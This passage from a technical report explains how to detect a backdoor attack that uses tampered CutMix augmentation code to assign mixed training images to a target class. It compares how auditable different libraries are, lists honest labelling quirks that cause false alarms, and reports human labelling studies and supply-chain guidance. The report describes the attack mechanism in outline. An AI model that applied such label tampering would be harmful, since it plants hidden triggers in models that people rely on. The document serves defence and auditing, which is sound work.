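Chance cannot explain such a rise. If the 50,000 labels were independent random draws, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50,000), or about 0.0013, so the increase is about 67 standard errors. Even in a single batch of 128 images, the same increase would exceed three standard errors. Over a full epoch, an increase of three standard errors would take only about 220 falsified examples, or 0.45% of the dataset.

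In some libraries, mixing should not change the total label weight of each class in a batch. PyTorch and MosaicML both use one box for the whole batch, and each image serves once as the first image and once as the partner. It therefore contributes λ to its class in one mixture and 1 − λ in another, which adds up to 1. A batch with 13 aeroplanes must still have a total aeroplane weight of 13 after mixing if the function is unaltered. If an altered function changed 13 of the 128 labels to aeroplane, the total would be about 25.

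A user could add this check on class totals to a training program in a few lines, but recomputing each label is much stronger. Totals do not identify the false examples, and a program that deliberately shows rare classes more often will legitimately change the totals. Errors can also cancel out. For example, the label formula in Kornia's older documentation swapped the weights of the two images, which made nearly every mixed label wrong but left the class totals the same on average. Recomputing the labels would have found this bug in the first batch.

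### What the libraries return

CutMix libraries differ in how much they tell the user about each mixture.

| Code | Returned with the mixed images | Partner | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornia | First label, partner's label and λ | Random | Separate for each image by default |
| PyTorch | One blended label | Previous image in the batch | One per batch |
| MosaicML, standalone function | Partner's label, λ and the box | Random, or chosen by the user | One per batch, or chosen by the user |
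| MosaicML, trainer | One blended label | Random | One per batch |

Kornia's format is the easiest to audit because it keeps the classes separate from the weight. To label a mixture of a cat and a dog "aeroplane", an altered function would have to return a false class number for at least one image. An auditor could detect this without any arithmetic by comparing the two class numbers with the stored dataset. If one of the images really were an aeroplane, the function could return correct class numbers and give the aeroplane too much weight, but then λ would not match the area.

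A blended label doesn't always show whether an image was mixed. A label of 1.0 cat could belong to a mixture of two cat images or to a cat image that the function did not mix. Nath's worked example also returns only the blended label.

PyTorch's version is still easy to audit, because it mixes each image with the one before it in the batch and uses the same λ for every mixture in that batch. If λ is 0.8125, every correct label in the batch is either split into 0.8125 and 0.1875 or undivided. An undivided label is correct only if the two mixed images belong to the same class, which a person could check by eye.

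The auditor also has to capture the labels at the right moment. According to MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.cutmix.cutmix* (2022), the trainer mixes the images before the model processes them but, by default, mixes the labels just before it calculates the loss. A tool that saved batches on their way into the model would record mixed images with their original labels. This might cause a false alarm and, worse, the tool would miss the labels that the model trains on.

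The trainer also has a mode that never creates a mixed label. It calculates the loss for each source label and takes a weighted average of the two. With cross-entropy, this has the same effect as a mixed label, but the auditor has to check the weight in the loss calculation rather than in the label.

### Honest labels that fail the check

Recomputing a mixed label can show that it breaks the area rule, but not that someone tampered with it, because several legitimate libraries produce labels that would fail a strict version of the check.

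Kornia's current documentation, *2D mix transforms*, describes an option called "use_correct_lambda", which makes λ the first image's share, as in the original CutMix paper. The option is off by default so that older programs keep working, and users who leave it off get a warning. An auditor therefore has to know which definition of λ applies.

MMPretrain, another training library, corrects λ by default after the edge of the image trims the box, but users can turn this off. Without the correction, the label would stay at 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog although the dog covers only 0.1875 of the picture. With otherwise standard settings, the gap would average about 18 percentage points, enough to set off a strict check on most trimmed boxes.

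Label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little weight from the correct class to all the others, could also cause false alarms. If it spreads 10% of the weight evenly over ten classes, the label for a mixture of a cat and a dog gives aeroplane a weight of 0.01.

These innocent deviations do not look much like the published attack, which gives the whole label to class 0 whatever the size of the box. They follow one formula for all images and favour no class. A sensible auditor would first work out which rule the library is meant to follow, then investigate anything that departs from it.

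Newer mixing methods can make labels harder to audit. The object-aware version of CutMix from Nauen and colleagues divides the label according to how many object pixels remain visible from each image. If the pasted box hides the cat completely and shows part of an aeroplane, the correct label is 1.0 aeroplane, which is also what the altered function with class-0 partners would return. The auditor can still recompute the label, but needs to have and trust the stored outline of the object in each training image. Other methods that Nauen and colleagues describe, such as SnapMix, set the label weights using activation maps, which show the regions a network relies on to recognise a class. If those maps come from the network being trained, an auditor would need a copy of it from the same training step.

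An augmentation that changes labels is not necessarily hard to audit, because the difficulty depends on whether a program can repeat the calculation. The altered image generator that Rance and colleagues tested left every label alone but is harder to check than CutMix, because someone has to look at each generated picture and decide whether it still matches its label.

### People as auditors

Rance and colleagues were considering manual label checks, and people are not very good at judging mixed images. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence of this, with judgements from 159 participants. It used mixup, which blends two whole images, so its results apply only indirectly to CutMix.

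In the main labelling experiment, 81 people judged 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 images. They knew which two classes each blend contained and estimated the proportions. The typical estimate was close to the truth for equal blends, but individual images could be far off. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. They were also less sure about more even mixtures:

| Share of the smaller component | Average confidence |
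|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.63 |

A separate group of 70 people chose the picture that looked most like an equal mixture of two classes. Their choices averaged close to the true midpoint, but for 101 of the 249 image pairs, at least one version of the test produced an answer off by 15 percentage points or more.

In a small follow-up, eight people labelled 100 blends without being told the classes, and they put 38.3% of the label weight on classes that were in neither source image. This is the most relevant result for an audit because, if people often see things in a blend that are not there, they may also accept a label for something that is not there.

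CutMix should be easier to judge because it leaves each piece unblended, and the edges of the box show roughly how much of the picture each piece covers. An auditor also doesn't need to estimate proportions to notice that a picture labelled "aeroplane" shows a cat and a dog. But nobody has given people unaltered and altered CutMix examples and counted how many false labels they find.

They would certainly run into confusing honest labels. *ResizeMix* (2020) pointed out that a random CutMix box may contain only background, and the next table breaks down the 17% of ImageNet mixtures in which Nauen and colleagues found an object missing:

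| What the mixture shows | Share of mixtures | Average weight for the missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Only background from the partner | 13.3% | 15.3% |
| Nothing of the first image's object | 3.7% | 45.4% |

For the smallest fifth of objects, one of the two problems affected 33% of mixtures.

Suppose a function falsifies the labels of 100 out of 1,000 mixtures, using partners from outside class 0, and labels the other 900 honestly. If the ImageNet rate of 17% applies, a reviewer who flags every label that names something not in the picture will catch about 90 false labels but also flag about 153 honest ones. Flagging only labels that give most of their weight to a missing object would cause far fewer false alarms, because honest CutMix usually gives such objects a small share.

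Checking mixed labels is also slow. Participants in the main labelling experiment took a median of 8.41 seconds per image. At that rate, one person would need about 117 hours to check a single epoch of CIFAR-10, and the next epoch would contain new mixtures. Collins and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to relabel every mixed image. An auditor could check a sample of 49 images in about seven minutes, but the statistical guarantee for that sample size holds only if the auditor recognises every false label.

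People are therefore better employed in investigating the examples that a program flags.

### Controls on augmentation code

Rance and colleagues advise users to check both the source code and the output of external augmentation libraries. For CutMix, both are practical.

The most effective control is for the user's own program to calculate the labels. MosaicML's standalone function accepts a box and a pairing that the user has chosen in advance. The user can keep the mixed images it returns and calculate the labels from the stored dataset with the area rule. The library then has no influence over the labels, and the user can still compare pixels to check that it mixed the images correctly.

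If the library has to produce the labels, the user should record enough to repeat each step. The random seed may be enough, but it reproduces the same boxes only if the program makes the same random draws in the same order, which a software update can change. Saving the box and the pairing is safer. The CIFAR networks in the CutMix trigger experiment trained on about 117,000 batches, so recording every box and pairing would take about 31 megabytes, with one box per batch and two bytes per number. The program should also check some of these records against the pixels, since malicious code could report a false box.

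A second implementation of CutMix is a good reference for an audit. Given the same batch, box and pairing, two untampered versions should produce identical images, and their labels should differ only by rounding. However, MosaicML's code applies the first box coordinate to rows, while PyTorch applies it to columns, so a box copied from one to the other can land in the wrong place. In a square image the box's area stays the same, so the labels would still match when the images differed.

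The reference should also come from a different origin, because two copies of the same malicious function would agree perfectly.

Code review is unusually easy here because little of the code deals with labels. PyTorch's label-mixing function turns the class numbers into vectors and adds them with weights λ and 1 − λ. Any code that writes a particular class number into a label or treats some images in a batch differently from others is suspicious. The algorithm that Rance and colleagues published does both. Reviewers should read the installed package, because attackers have released malicious versions that did not match the public source code.

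Fixing the package version and verifying its checksum keep the reviewed code from changing. A digital signature can also show who released a package, but not whether the code is malicious. The signature may not help if an attacker takes over the project's own release system, as happened with Ultralytics.

### Official guidance

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) on March 6, lists five kinds of supply chain component that organisations may need to manage: data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services. A CutMix library is software, so an organisation that follows this list should include it in its inventory and risk assessment. The guidance's data checks mostly suit attacks other than CutMix backdoors.

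The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of changes to the guidance, highlights advice to quarantine and test data before using it internally. This would help against a poisoned dataset, but altered CutMix creates its false examples during training, after that test. An organisation could catch them by also testing the augmented batches.

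The summary also recommends performance tests to verify that models behave as expected. To catch a CutMix backdoor, these tests would have to include mixed images and check whether the model keeps predicting the same unrelated class.

*AI Data Security*, a joint information sheet from May 2025 hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from. The US National Security Agency explains that signatures can authenticate trusted revisions of data. A signature on the stored dataset would remain valid throughout a CutMix attack, but it would still help an auditor, who needs unaltered source labels to recompute the mixed ones.
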